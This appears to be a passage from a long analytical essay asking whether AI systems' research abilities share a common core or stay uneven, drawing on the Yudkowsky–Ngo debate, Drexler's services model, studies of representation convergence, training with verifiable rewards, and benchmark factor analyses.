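Yudkowsky couldn't rule out that a machine might be a skilled scientist by having 10,000 shallow thoughts a minute instead of one deep thought an hour, but this would have surprised him. He and Ngo both expected mathematics to be shallower than science, and Ngo predicted that mathematics would resemble Go in this respect.

### Which designs a search finds first

The idea of a common core is consistent with Yudkowsky's claim that the space of minds contains almost anything, because his prediction was about the first system that people are likely to find with methods like today's. He told Ngo that there is very little that every design in the space must have. One could in principle build a machine that can drive red cars but can't drive blue ones. If we had a textbook from a hundred years in the future, with methods that really worked, we could even build a superintelligence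 that believed 2 + 2 = 5.

Bensinger distinguishes the narrow systems that are possible in principle from the general reasoners he expects people to build first. Finding one design with separable research abilities in the space of possible minds would therefore not refute him or Yudkowsky.

Yudkowsky expected the general design to come first because hard problems contain many smaller ones. An easy way to solve them all is to use patterns that overlap and fit together, and these patterns also work on new problems. He thought many kinds of search would find such patterns before finding a separate solution to every problem.

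A simple calculation shows when this would be true. Suppose separate programs take 300 bits per research task, while a common core takes 1,000 bits, plus 50 per task to adapt it. The total lengths are as follows:

| Number of tasks | Separate programs | Common core with adaptations |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 300 | 1,050 |
| 2 | 600 | 1,100 |
| 4 | 1,200 | 1,200 |
| 8 | 2,400 | 1,400 |
| 20 | 6,000 | 2,000 |

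A search weighted toward short programs will find separate programs if there are fewer than four tasks and the common core if there are more. With eight tasks, if each extra bit halves a program's weight, the common core is 2¹⁰⁰⁰ times more probable than the separate programs, so the search would practically never find them, even though they exist.

These numbers are invented, and the result depends on them. If the core took 10,000 bits, using it would give a shorter program only for more than 40 tasks. If adapting it to each new task took 300 bits, the program would never be shorter. The calculation also assumes that the search prefers short programs, which may not be true of how people build AI.

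Still, the table helps explain why the two men could draw different lessons from similar facts. Ngo's theorem prover has one task, or a few closely related ones, so it may never need the core. Yudkowsky was thinking about work that includes many different problems, where solving each one separately would take a lot of resources. Tasks are also hard to count. If proving theorems includes choosing intermediate results, inventing definitions and noticing analogies, that apparently single task might be enough to make the core worthwhile.

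Once a system has the core, each new task requires only 50 bits instead of 300. As with the blue car, the system may not be able to do the new task yet, but it is much closer than a system without the core.

Even with a common core, a system's abilities can be unequal. Suppose the core gives a system 6 points out of 10 at both proving theorems and choosing problems, and special training adds 4 more at proving. Its profile is then (10, 6). A core this strong would rule out the theorem prover with profile (10, 1), but this system could still be superhuman at proofs and ordinary at choosing problems.

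### Many separate skills

The opposing view goes back to at least 2008, when the economist Robin Hanson debated Yudkowsky about whether an AI could rapidly improve itself until it was far more powerful than people, which Yudkowsky called "FOOM". By Yudkowsky's account, Hanson thought that developers would have to train AI in many specific domains, and that what it learned in one would not carry over to the others.

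If Hanson is right, an AI's research profile depends mostly on which abilities its developers have worked on. An AI trained heavily in formal proofs but not at all in laboratory methods would be strong at proofs and hopeless at lab work. In the table, his view would mean that the common core doesn't exist, or that adapting it to a new task takes almost as much work as writing a separate program.

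Yudkowsky took GPT-3 as strong evidence against Hanson. It had a simpler architecture than Yudkowsky had expected a general system to need, and it generalised across more subjects. In another conversation with Ngo, he admitted that he had overlooked this possibility in 2008 because he had concentrated on self-improving AIs rather than the more boring prospect of scaling up.

GPT-3 shows that a single architecture can learn many subjects. It is weaker evidence that training in one subject produces skill in another, because its training text covered an enormous range of subjects. A system trained only on formal proofs that turned out to be good at planning experiments would be much better evidence for a common core.

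### Research as a collection of services

In *Reframing Superintelligence*, the engineer Drexler (2019) describes how machines could do all kinds of research without any of them being a general researcher. He starts from how people develop AI rather than from the idea of a mind. Research and development consists of many smaller tasks. If advances in AI let people automate more and more human tasks, people will also be able to automate the tasks that make up AI research, which will speed up further automation without any single machine having to do everything.

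In 2019, researchers were already using software to search for better network designs, settings and training methods. Drexler expected that people would still have to supply the fundamental ideas and define what the software should search through for some time. But even fairly narrow automation could make testing those ideas much quicker.

Eric Drexler uses the term "comprehensive AI services" for an eventual collection of AI services that work together. One service might interpret a client's request, another might suggest designs, others might build and test them, and some would coordinate the rest. General intelligence would then be a property of the whole collection, including its ability to develop new services. The ability profile would depend on what one measures, because each service could be extremely uneven even if the collection were good at every part of research.

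Drexler also separates the ability to learn from what a system has learned. A system with a perfectly general learning algorithm could acquire any particular skill, but might not, because time, information and computing power are limited. Systems that share a learning method could therefore have very different talents. This is a serious objection to any argument that infers a balanced set of abilities from a shared learning method alone.

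Drexler disagrees with Yudkowsky more directly about what happens when developers push a system hard to do a task well. Yudkowsky expects that enough pressure will produce general machinery. Drexler expects the pressure to make the system concentrate on the task, because anything else wastes resources. They may be thinking of different kinds of pressure. If developers care only about quality, a general core may be the easiest way to get it. If they also care about saving resources, they have no reason to give a single-task system a core of 1,000 bits when a program of 300 bits will do.

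But Drexler doesn't think that a narrow task requires narrow knowledge. His example is a translation service, which might translate better with a deep knowledge of psychology, history, geophysics and chemistry, though it would use this knowledge only to translate. As with Yudkowsky's blue car, a service that does only one task could perhaps learn related ones easily. For example, a system that understands chemistry well enough to translate the most difficult research papers may need only a little more training to criticise them.

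The services model also works better for research if the work can be divided cleanly. One service could search for a proof while a second judged which approaches were worth continuing, without the delays of a human helper. But the second service would still have to understand the proof. If judging a proof takes most of the same abilities as finding one, each service will need most of a mathematician's abilities, and dividing the work won't make either service's abilities very uneven.

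### The trouble with an unseen core

Yudkowsky needs to show that research tasks rely on many of the same mechanisms, and that training is likely to produce these shared mechanisms before it produces separate solutions. His opponents need to show that separate or shallow methods can do the deepest parts of research, such as inventing new concepts, before someone builds a system that has the shared mechanisms. Drexler also needs to show that the parts of research are simple enough to divide among services that don't each need those mechanisms.

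The main weakness of Yudkowsky's case is that he could not describe the core in enough detail for anyone to check his claim. He told Ngo that he had often failed to explain it, and that to understand it people probably had to work through exercises he didn't yet know how to write. He may have been right about the core and bad at explaining it. But without a more detailed description, nobody can tell whether the core includes choosing problems or designing experiments, or how much extra training those abilities would need.

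Yudkowsky compared the idea to a watch. The minute hand and the second hand share a battery and a timing mechanism, and a few gears make them move at different speeds. Someone who can't see inside might think the speeds have unrelated causes. Similarly, scientific insight and deliberate planning might look separate to us only because we can't see what produces them.

This is possible, but two clocks in a closed box would also look separate, and they would turn out to be separate when we opened it. Ngo had made a similar point in September, saying that we tend to lump human abilities together when we don't know how they work. Yudkowsky agreed that this happens. Someone who knew nothing about eyes and ears, or the parts of the brain that serve them, would be too ready to assume that any sentient being can both see and hear. So not knowing the mechanisms can mislead us in either direction.

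There is also little evidence to generalise from. Ngo asked for successful advance predictions from Yudkowsky's theory, because people easily overestimate how well an elegant theory fits facts they already know. Yudkowsky replied that we have only two major examples of general optimisation, natural selection and humans, and must reason from them as best we can. He pointed out that creatures that evolved on the savannah later went to the moon. He thought that although the human brain is large, the structure that makes its behaviour coherent is simple, and that a simple structure can work in situations very different from those that produced it.

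The moon landings are good evidence that abilities can generalise a long way. They are weaker evidence that research abilities come as a package, because all the people involved had brains of the same basic design. The other example, natural selection, seems to count against a package, because it has produced extremely good designs, such as eyes, wings and brains, without forming a hypothesis or proving anything. Yudkowsky could reply that natural selection is very slow and is not a mind, but that would leave the moon landings as the only example.

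Ngo thought a deep theory should also lead to discoveries in unexpected places, as probability theory did. Yudkowsky answered that his theory correctly predicts, for example, that people will want some things more than others and act on what they think is likely, but that such predictions seem too obvious to impress anyone. Hanson or Drexler could accept these predictions too, and none of them concerns how much a system trained on one part of research would learn about the others. One could test this by training a system on proofs alone and measuring how much more training it needed before it could design a good experiment, compared with a similar system that had never seen a proof.

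## Which designs can be reached in practice

A design is reachable if an actual development process is likely to find it. Developers usually begin training a general system on an enormous amount of human writing, rarely on proofs alone, and this choice affects which designs are reachable. A design can be possible without being reachable. For example, some string of binary digits encodes a superb prover that can't identify which theorems matter, but perhaps no sequence of small improvements to a neural network leads to it.

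In *Why “Everyone Dies” Gets AGI All Wrong*, the AI researcher Ben Goertzel expects people to draw AGIs from a "very biased distribution", giving them some version of human values and the initial purpose of serving at least some humans. He accepts that a mind picked at random from mind space would, as others claim, almost certainly not care about humans, or at least that this is probably true, but he replies that picking a mind at random would be bizarre and difficult.

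A biased distribution of designs need not be centred on the human research profile. A company that sells software has good reason to want a brilliant programmer but little reason to want a philosopher. The reachable designs could also be few but very different from each other, as a chess program and a translation program are. Developers will reach some designs that nobody wanted, by making a small mistake while aiming for something else.

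### Evolution, hand design and training

The following table compares three processes that have produced intelligent or partly intelligent systems.

| Process | What it selects for | What information it uses | Typical profile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evolution | Surviving offspring | Which animals left more descendants | Broad, and strongest at perception, movement and social life |
| Hand design | Meeting a specification | What the designers can state explicitly | Excellent at a few well-defined tasks and useless at others |
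| Neural network training | Low error or high reward | Examples and scores | Depends on the examples and on what earns a reward |

A designer can make large jumps through the space of possible minds, but only to designs that people understand. Mathematicians can write down the rules of proof but can't define importance, so we should expect hand design to produce a prover that can't judge which theorems are important.

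A neural network contains a huge number of adjustable values, called weights, which usually start out random. The training program gives the network an example, measures the error in its answer, and changes every weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error. After enough repetitions, the network may have skills that its developers couldn't describe, if the examples contain some evidence of them.

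In *My Objections to “We’re All Gonna Die with Eliezer Yudkowsky”*, the AI alignment researcher Quintin Pope compares the genome to training code and the connections between neurons to a model's weights. Evolution changes only the genome, which creates Ngo's genomic bottleneck, while training changes the weights directly. On this comparison, human research ability depends on what a person has studied as well as on what evolution selected for, and an AI's depends heavily on its training data. Pope adds that the transformer, the standard network architecture, was designed for language but also learns to recognise images, play games and process audio with almost no changes. Most of the difference between a vision model and a language model therefore comes from the data.

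### Pope's reply about the width of mind space

In a podcast interview, Yudkowsky described mind space as a giant sphere with all humans in one tiny corner. Pope thinks this picture is extremely misleading, because real data with many dimensions almost never fill a sphere. For example, a digital image with a million pixels has at least a million dimensions, but nearly all combinations of pixel values look like static. Photographs lie on thin sheets and strands, which mathematicians call manifolds, with vast gaps between them. Pope expects the powerful minds that people could build in the near future to form a surprisingly small manifold too.

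He cites a technique that trains a network of about 30 million weights while keeping it on a manifold of at most 40 dimensions. He acknowledges that ordinary training, which adjusts all the weights at once, is much less restrictive, but he still expects the number of dimensions to be tiny compared with that of the whole space.

Designs can be far apart even if they vary along only a few dimensions. A wire has only one dimension, but it can stretch across a concert hall. If a research profile consists of eight abilities, as in Shockley's model, eight dimensions are enough for all of them to vary independently, and 40 are more than enough. Pope therefore also needs a reason to think that the manifold lies near human minds.

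Pope gives two reasons. The first is that brains and leading AI systems learn in similar ways, mostly by predicting what they will observe, with a smaller amount of reinforcement learning (learning from rewards). The researchers who built these systems were mostly looking for whatever worked best on language, not trying to copy the brain, and Pope takes the similarity as a sign that few methods work. The second is that developers have a limited choice of training data. Most of it is human text, much of that from Common Crawl, a large collection of web pages.

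These are better reasons than the number of dimensions, but they don't imply that an AI's abilities will match ours. Pope himself thinks the most likely outcome is AI that can transform the world but is still worse than humans at some tasks. His example from 2023 is OpenAI's GPT-4, which did better than most people on many difficult exams but couldn't reliably count the words in a sentence.

### Learning from what people write

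Jacob Cannell argues in *Contra Yudkowsky on AI Doom* (2023) that training a neural network on the internet partly distils human minds, because the internet is a large collection of outputs from human brains. Distillation copies a network by training a second network on many examples of the first one's inputs and outputs. It often works well, and it doesn't require seeing the first network's weights. Cannell concludes that the width of mind space is "completely irrelevant".

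He says that he and others who took this view correctly predicted that language models would have human-like quirks, such as responding to flattery and struggling to multiply large numbers. But multiplication is a poor example. The multiplication results people publish are usually correct, because people use calculators, so a system that only copied published text should learn correct answers. The models' difficulty must therefore come at least partly from how the network calculates, and people may struggle for a different reason.

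Cannell's own figures also show how training on human data can produce a mix of abilities that no human has. He estimates that people think at about 10 tokens per second, or roughly 10 billion tokens in 30 years. By this measure, GPT-3 learned from about 50 lifetimes of data, and GPT-4 perhaps from 1,000. He describes GPT-4 as knowing far more than any one person but lacking much of a human expert's "fluid intelligence", the ability to reason about unfamiliar problems. An AI researcher with these abilities might notice that a method from geology could solve a problem in medicine, because it has read about both, but then fail to adapt the method.

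Distillation can also copy only what the outputs reveal. A mathematics paper contains the finished proof, but usually not the approaches its author abandoned. A chemistry paper may give the temperature of a reaction without mentioning that the mixture looked wrong. If Cannell is right, AIs trained on text should be most humanlike when explaining and reviewing research, and less so when dropping a hopeless approach or noticing trouble in a laboratory.

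### Modelling people without being like them

Bensinger argues that a system can imitate humans without being human, just as one can model clouds without being a cloud. He thinks we are more likely to confuse the model with its subject when both are intelligent. In his view, most systems that could imitate people well enough to do very advanced science would be complex, alien processes that happened to be good at imitation, and perhaps at much else, rather than humans with some noise added.

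This is a strong reply to the claim that AIs will have human motives or ways of thinking, but a weaker one to claims about their abilities. Although a simulated cloud doesn't make anything wet, a program that accurately predicts a grandmaster's moves can play chess like a grandmaster. Similarly, a system that could always predict which problem a good mathematician would choose next would, for practical purposes, have that mathematician's taste, even if it made its choices in a completely different way.

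The analogy matters more when the system faces something new. Two different mechanisms can agree on all the training examples and disagree elsewhere, and original research consists largely of situations outside the training data. Bensinger makes a similar point about safety, saying that nearly everything one would want from an AI doing novel science lies outside its training examples. So on his account, we can expect human-like judgement about familiar problems, but have no assurance of it in a field that didn't exist when training ended.

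Predicting human text can also require more than human ability. A paper's table of results may come from a year of experiments. A system that predicted the numbers from the method description alone would be better at forecasting experiments than the researchers who ran them. Training on human text therefore does not strictly limit a system to human ability, although prediction may be a very inefficient way to exceed it.

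### Whether different networks learn the same things

If most successful networks learned similar things regardless of how people built them, the reachable designs would vary much less than the possible ones. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) proposes that networks are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. A representation is the list of numbers that a network produces internally for an input, and two inputs are close if their lists are similar.

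They tested this with pictures from Wikipedia and their captions. For each picture, they found the ten others that a vision model placed nearest to it, and the ten captions that a language model placed nearest to its caption. They then counted how many of those captions belonged to those pictures. The overlap with vision models tended to be larger for more capable language models, even though each type had trained on only one kind of data. In a separate comparison of 78 vision models, the ones that solved more tasks were also more alike.

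Huh and colleagues suggest three reasons for convergence:

- Fewer representations work for many tasks than for a few, so general training leaves fewer options.
- Larger networks are more likely to be able to represent the best solution, if there is one.
- Networks tend to find simple solutions, and this tendency may be stronger in larger ones.

The agreement was still limited. The highest score was about 0.16 out of 1, so fewer than two of the ten neighbours matched on average. This is well above the score of about 0.01 expected by chance with 1,024 pictures.

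*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) narrowed the claim. It found that some measures give larger networks higher scores even when their representations are unrelated. Researchers also often compare every layer of one network with every layer of another and report the best match, which favours networks with more layers. To correct for both problems, Gröger and colleagues shuffled the pairs, measured how much agreement remained by chance, and adjusted the scores. Most of the apparent convergence in overall structure disappeared, but the networks still matched in which items they placed near each other.

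Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026), in *Back into Plato's Cave*, questioned even this agreement. In a small collection, two models may choose the same neighbour because nothing is closer. In a large one, a vision model might match a photo of a car to one of another car at the same angle, while a language model matches its caption to one about the same make of car. When they increased the collection from 1,024 items to 15 million, the agreement score between vision and language models for ten neighbours fell from 0.135 to 0.008, but models trained on the same kind of data still agreed. They conclude that vision and language models share broad categories but organise the details differently.

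Researchers still disagree about how models' representations converge. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) found that the agreement extends beyond near neighbours. The team linked all the items in each representation into a single network with the shortest possible total length, and more capable models shared more of these links. The models agreed much less about the exact distances between items. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) calls the evidence for convergence overwhelming but acknowledges that there is no consensus on what the representations are converging to.

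The result most relevant to research comes from *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?* (Herbst, Roschmann and colleagues, 2026), which used detailed captions to compare 21 language models with a vision model. Agreement with the vision model correlated with scores on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge (0.66), and ARC, a set of science questions (0.73). It did not correlate significantly with scores on GSM8K, a set of mathematical word problems, although Huh and colleagues had found that mathematical scores rose with agreement in older models. Herbst and colleagues suggest that pictures and text share knowledge about the world, which mathematical reasoning uses less directly.

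Convergence gives some reason to expect AIs to agree about which things are similar, such as which animals or materials belong together, but little reason to expect them to be equally good at proofs or at choosing what to prove. Two chemists may classify molecules the same way while only one can design a good experiment.

It also doesn't follow that the networks are converging on human minds. Huh and colleagues cite evidence that networks resemble brains in some ways, but *Platonic Representations in the Human Brain* (2026) notes that brain data are noisy and vary between people, which makes shared structure hard to recover. Huh and colleagues also point out that AI researchers often try to imitate human reasoning and favour designs that suit existing chips, which may explain some of the similarity. They limit their argument to systems that have to do many tasks. A specialised system, perhaps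 a theorem prover, may do better with shortcuts that have little to do with the rest of reality.

### Rewards that a computer can check

After learning from human text, many systems go through reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. *From Code Foundation Models to Agents and Applications* (2025), a survey of AI for programming, describes rewards that depend directly on correctness, such as whether a program passes all its tests. In a common version, the process has four steps:

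1. The system receives a problem with a known answer or an automatic test.
2. It makes several attempts.
3. A checking program marks each attempt as right or wrong.
4. Training makes the successful attempts more likely and the unsuccessful ones less likely.

A system that learns only to predict text scores best by writing what a person would have written, but a system that learns from a checker gets the same reward for a correct answer whether or not any person would have thought of it. The second system's methods and errors may therefore differ from those of humans.

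Mathematics and code suit this method especially well because answers can be checked even when the problem is new. A proof-checking program can verify a proof of a theorem that nobody has proved before, and tests can show that a new program is faster than the old one. In other subjects, checking often requires a reference answer from an expert. *CAPE* (2025) describes work in which different AI models, given such reference answers, largely agreed on whether answers in medicine, chemistry and economics were correct. That could extend the method to much of textbook science. But an unsolved research problem has no reference answer, and neither does the question of which theorems are worth proving.

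The starting point still limits what training can reach. Suppose a system makes 16 attempts at each problem. If each attempt has a 1 in 10 chance of success, the system will solve 81 per cent of the problems at least once. If the chance is 1 in 1,000, it will solve only 1.6 per cent. When every attempt fails, the checker finds nothing for the system to imitate. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026), a survey, reports that this kind of training can make a system more reliable while narrowing the range of problems it solves, but that longer training can sometimes make rare successes more common. Checkable rewards may therefore move a system far from its human starting point, but mostly in directions where it already succeeds occasionally.

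### How far the gains spread

Rewarding proofs would make the profile less lopsided if it also improved other abilities. Some transfer occurs. Maniparambil, Karuvally and colleagues (2026), in *When RL Suppresses Its Own Vocabulary*, gave a small language model extra training using only logic puzzles, and its ceiling on hard mathematics problems rose from 16 to 36 per cent. But puzzles and mathematics both have answers that a computer can check, so the result is only weak evidence about whether judgement would improve.

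In *Where and What to Reward?*, Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026) compared checkable and open-ended tasks directly. They trained copies of the same small model on 5,000 prompts each. One copy did mathematics problems and was rewarded for each correct answer. Another answered ordinary requests and was rewarded by a second AI model trained to predict human preferences. The table gives percentage scores on tests of mathematics (MATH500), programming (HumanEval) and open-ended conversation (AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard).

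| Test | Before | Rewarded for correct mathematics | Rewarded for good conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500 | 71.6 | 79.8 | 79.2 |
| HumanEval | 58.5 | 82.9 | 82.3 |
| AlpacaEval 2 | 4.3 | 29.9 | 61.2 |
| Arena-Hard | 26.5 | 64.2 | 79.4 |

Training on mathematics improved everything, including conversation, but its gains on two conversation benchmarks were only 45 per cent (AlpacaEval) and 71 per cent (Arena-Hard) as large as those from training on conversation. A different model trained on 46 times as many checkable prompts did no better at conversation. These results support the idea that training with checkable rewards improves checkable abilities more than others.

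The last column, however, shows that rewarding good conversation improved mathematics almost as much as rewarding correct mathematics. Training on mathematics directly had a clear advantage only on the hardest competition problems, where it scored 14.3 per cent against 11.7. Yin and colleagues' training runs each took only a few hours, so they may have mostly brought out abilities the model had already learned from text. Much longer training could widen the gap. Conversation is also only a rough stand-in for research judgement, where feedback is much slower.

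### From a human start to an uneven profile

The human-data argument and the effect of checkable rewards are compatible, because they mostly concern different stages of training. Suppose that learning from human text gives a system a score of 5 out of 10 for both proving theorems and choosing problems, and that checkable rewards then add 5 points for proving. The final profile depends on how much of this gain carries over to choosing problems:

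- If none of it does, the profile is (10, 5).
- If half of it does, the profile is (10, 7.5).
- If all of it does, the profile is (10, 10).

Pope and Cannell give reasons to expect the first stage to produce roughly human judgement. If Yudkowsky is right about a common core, much of the later gain should carry over, while Hanson's view implies that little of it will. But none of these cases produces the profile (10, 1), the prover with no taste. A system that started from human text would reach that profile only if the second stage destroyed judgement it already had. This could happen if developers rewarded only proofs for long enough, since nothing in the reward would protect judgement.

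Developers could also skip the first stage. AlphaZero learned chess and Go by playing against itself, without studying human games, and a laboratory could try something similar by training a system from random weights and rewarding only formal proofs that a computer accepts. Neither Pope's argument about data nor Cannell's argument about distillation would apply to such a system, so a profile of (10, 1) would be much easier to reach. It is less clear whether the system could also become an AGI, because it would have to learn about the rest of the world from something other than proofs.

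## How evenly current AI systems perform across research tasks

Most of today's leading AI systems were first trained on human text, so their strengths and weaknesses can show how far later training has moved them from that starting point. Researchers can check whether models that do well on one test also do well on others, or compare how well AI systems do different parts of research.

Scores on different tests mostly rise together. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, compared how different benchmarks (standard tests) rank the same models. The median correlation between two rankings was 0.73, where 1 means both tests put the models in the same order and 0 means the orders are unrelated. The median was 0.79 for tests in the same category, such as two coding tests, and 0.68 for tests in different categories. So a model that beats another at mathematics will usually beat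 it at coding too.

### How to extract a general factor

Researchers often summarise this agreement with a general factor. The simplest version of the calculation has four steps:

1. Make a table with a row for each model and a column for each test.
2. Rescale every column to have an average of 0 and a variance of 1, so that a test marked out of 1,000 doesn't count for more than one marked out of 10.
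3. Find the weighted sum of the columns that varies most from model to model, with the squares of the weights adding up to 1. This sum is the first principal component.
4. Divide its variance by the total variance of all the columns.

Suppose there are *n* tests and every pair has the same positive correlation *r*. Each column has a variance of 1, so the total is *n*. The sum that varies most gives every test equal weight, and its variance is 1 + (*n* − 1)*r*. Its share of the total is therefore

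(1 + (*n* − 1)*r*) ÷ *n*.

With 12 tests and a correlation of 0.79 between every pair, the largest component accounts for about 81 per cent of the variation in scores. If the tests were unrelated, it would account for 1/12, or about 8 per cent. In a small table, chance can make one component larger than the others, so researchers repeat the calculation on random tables of the same size and keep only the components that clearly exceed the random ones. Factor analysis, a related method, separates the variation that tests share from the variation unique to each test.

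### One large factor and some smaller ones

*One Capability or Many?* (Zhu, 2026) analysed 12 benchmarks from a public leaderboard, including tests of academic knowledge, scientific coding and paid professional work. Complete scores were available for 96 configurations, each a model at one setting of reasoning effort. The average correlation between benchmarks was 0.79, and the first component explained 79.4 per cent of the variance. No other component was larger than chance would produce.

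Zeng and Papailiopoulos (2026), in *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval*, collected public scores for 84 models on 133 benchmarks. They found only 23 per cent of the possible scores, so they ran their calculation on smaller groups of models and benchmarks with complete scores. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) covers more models, while *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) covers a small set with complete scores. *AGC-Bench* (2026) covers creative work instead of standard academic tests.

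| Analysis | Models | Tests | Share of variance for the first component or factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhu | 96 configurations | 12 | 79.4% |
| Zeng and Papailiopoulos, widest group of models | 42 | 4 | 90.4% |
| Zeng and Papailiopoulos, widest group of tests | 6 | 13 | 89.6% |
| *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* | 156 | 10 | 75% |
| *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* | 19 | 5 | 90% |
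| *AGC-Bench* | 83 | 6 creative domains | 81.5% |

According to *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, a single general factor usually explains 40 to 60 per cent of the variation in people's test scores. A single factor seems to explain even more of the variation in AI models' scores.

In *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, Epoch AI analysed the data behind its Capabilities Index, a single score for general capability, and found that the first component accounts for a smaller share of the variance, about half. Many of the scores in this analysis were missing, and Epoch AI had to estimate them from similar cases. Epoch AI builds the index by comparing benchmarks that the same models have taken, working out which are harder, and giving higher scores to models that do better on the harder ones.

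The variation left after the main component is harder to interpret. Epoch AI found a second component that was only borderline significant. Models that scored high on it were good at tasks such as operating a computer but relatively weak at vision and advanced mathematics. The top five were all versions of Anthropic's Claude, so Epoch AI named the component "Claudiness". Zeng and Papailiopoulos found a second component with coding and long documents at one end and competition mathematics and web search at the other. Both analyses suggest that models have particular strengths, but they differ on which strengths go together.

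The number of factors also varies between studies. According to Zhu, earlier researchers found between one and eight, depending on the data and the rule for deciding which factors to keep. The *ADELE technical blog* also attributes the variation to the choice of tests, which need to cover most of the relevant aspects of intelligence.

Zhu therefore also tested whether a model's score on one benchmark could be predicted from its scores on the other eleven. For four benchmarks of professional and computer-based work, a simple average of the other scores explained 77 per cent of the variation, and three factors explained 81 per cent. The improvement was small but larger than chance would explain, although it disappeared with a different family of prediction methods. A single number apparently captures most, but not all, of what these benchmarks measure about a model.

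Some studies have found less even performance. *DEPART* (2026) tested models in several languages on mathematics, common sense and working out what a pronoun refers to. A model's overall average typically differed from the others' by about 6 percentage points, but its score on a particular test typically differed by about 12 points from what that average would suggest. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* found a correlation of only 0.04 between a programming test and a test of difficult general knowledge, although such correlations can be based on as few as five models.

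### Why scores can rise together without a common core

A general factor is a pattern in benchmark scores, whereas a common core is supposed to be a mechanism inside each system. Epoch AI describes two ways the pattern could arise. In a "deep" world, one underlying ability determines how well a model does at tasks that look unrelated, so improving that ability improves performance on all of them. In a "contingent" world, developers have to work on each ability separately, but they improve them all at once because customers want all of them. Yudkowsky's view fits the deep world and Hanson's fits the contingent one, but the two worlds would produce very similar benchmark scores.

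To see how strong the effect of time can be, suppose developers release two models a year and a separate team works on each of two abilities.

| Year | Model | Proving theorems | Choosing problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | A | 20 | 30 |
| 2024 | B | 30 | 20 |
| 2025 | C | 50 | 60 |
| 2025 | D | 60 | 50 |
| 2026 | E | 80 | 90 |
| 2026 | F | 90 | 80 |

The correlation between scores for proofs and scores for choosing problems is 0.92, so the first principal component accounts for 96 per cent of the variance. But in every year the model that is better at proofs is worse at choosing problems, so the correlation comes entirely from both teams' models improving over time.

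Zhu checked for this by removing the part of each score that a model's release date predicts. In a factor analysis with three factors, the largest factor's share of the common variance fell from 74.5 to 59.6 per cent. The drop is uncertain, as the 95 per cent interval for the change runs from a rise of about 5 points to a fall of about 33. This adjustment also removes some real differences in ability, because later models have better data and training methods. But the result suggests a large factor may remain even among models of the same age.

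Model size has a similar effect. Zhu describes how Ryan Kearns, in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026), removed the part of each score that size predicts, which lowered the average correlation between tests from 0.64 to 0.48. A larger network could do better on every test because it has a better common core or because it has more room for thousands of separate skills, and we can't tell which from its size alone.

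Epoch AI takes Claudiness as slight evidence for the contingent world. Anthropic concentrated on agentic coding (writing and running code with little supervision), and its models did not also become exceptional at advanced mathematics. An unusual test that no developer had prepared for would give better evidence. If scores on it still followed the general factor, separate effort would be a poor explanation. Epoch AI points out that such a test is hard to find because outsiders don't know what the models saw in training.

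A model's abilities can be unbalanced even when a single general factor explains all the variation in scores between models. If four models scored (4, 1), (6, 2), (8, 3) and (10, 4) for proving theorems and choosing problems, the correlation would be exactly 1, but every model would be much worse at choosing problems than at proving theorems. Rescaling each test's scores removes this difference because it replaces each score with its distance from that test's average. These studies can therefore show whether a better model is usually better at everything, but comparing a model's strengths with a human researcher's requires looking at the parts of research separately.

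### Mathematical problems, solved and unsolved

AI systems now do extremely well on hard mathematical problems whose answers are already known. When Epoch AI launched FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of research-level problems, in July 2025, the best score was about 5 per cent. QbitAI reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026) that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had scored 97.6 per cent on a corrected version with 43 problems. Astra also solved the only problem left in the set that no AI had solved before.

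Open problems are a tougher test. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) presents 68 problems associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős that were unsolved in August 2026. Thomas Bloom, who maintains a catalogue of Erdős problems, picked them for their importance and difficulty. He chose from 652 open problems, according to *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026). A model has one attempt at each problem and can spend up to $300 and 72 hours on it. To succeed, it has to write a proof or disproof in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step.

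Astra solved 2 of the 68, while GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Fable 5 solved none. But we can't attribute all of the difference between 97.6 and 3 per cent to originality, because writing a proof in Lean can be a large project. When an OpenAI model resolved another of Erdős's questions, about distances between points, its proof in ordinary mathematical language was 18 pages long. The Lean version was 1.2 million lines long, mainly because it had to include a proof of a deep result that wasn't in Lean's library.

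Epoch AI also gave Astra further attempts with larger budgets and varied set-ups. Across all its attempts, which cost more than $220,000 in total, Astra solved five of the problems at least once. It disproved one in all six attempts and proved another in all four, but it failed in all 172 attempts at the problems outside these five. So its ability was very uneven even among problems that one expert had selected by the same criteria.

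People have since solved more of the set, with or without AI. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) lists 17 of the 68 problems as solved by 29 October 2026, many of them by proofs among the more than 700 that OpenAI released that month. Astra's score in the fixed test is unchanged, because these solutions didn't have to meet the $300 limit. But they show that one failure on a small budget is weak evidence that a problem is beyond AI.

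Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* describes AI's contributions to mathematics as an existence proof that AI can do highly significant work. Those contributions are evidence that AI can prove theorems, but little evidence that it can choose which ones to prove. On the Erdős test, Bloom made that choice. SiliconANGLE (2026) made a similar point when Astra produced Lean proofs for ten open problems. Lean can check that a proof is valid, but a mathematician still has to check that the formal statement matches the original question and judge whether the result matters.

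### Engineering towards a fixed score

AI systems are also very good at improving something when a program can measure the improvement. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports results from a test the company gives each new model. The model receives code for training a small AI system and has to make the code run as fast as possible while still passing the same correctness checks. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times faster on average. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times faster. Anthropic estimates that a skilled researcher would need four to eight hours to make it 4 times faster.

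These are Anthropic's figures for its own products. Anthropic also warns that the speedup depends on how much the starting code can be improved, so one can't expect to train a real model 52 times faster. The comparison between models is more useful because they all started with the same task, and it shows a very large gain in less than a year.

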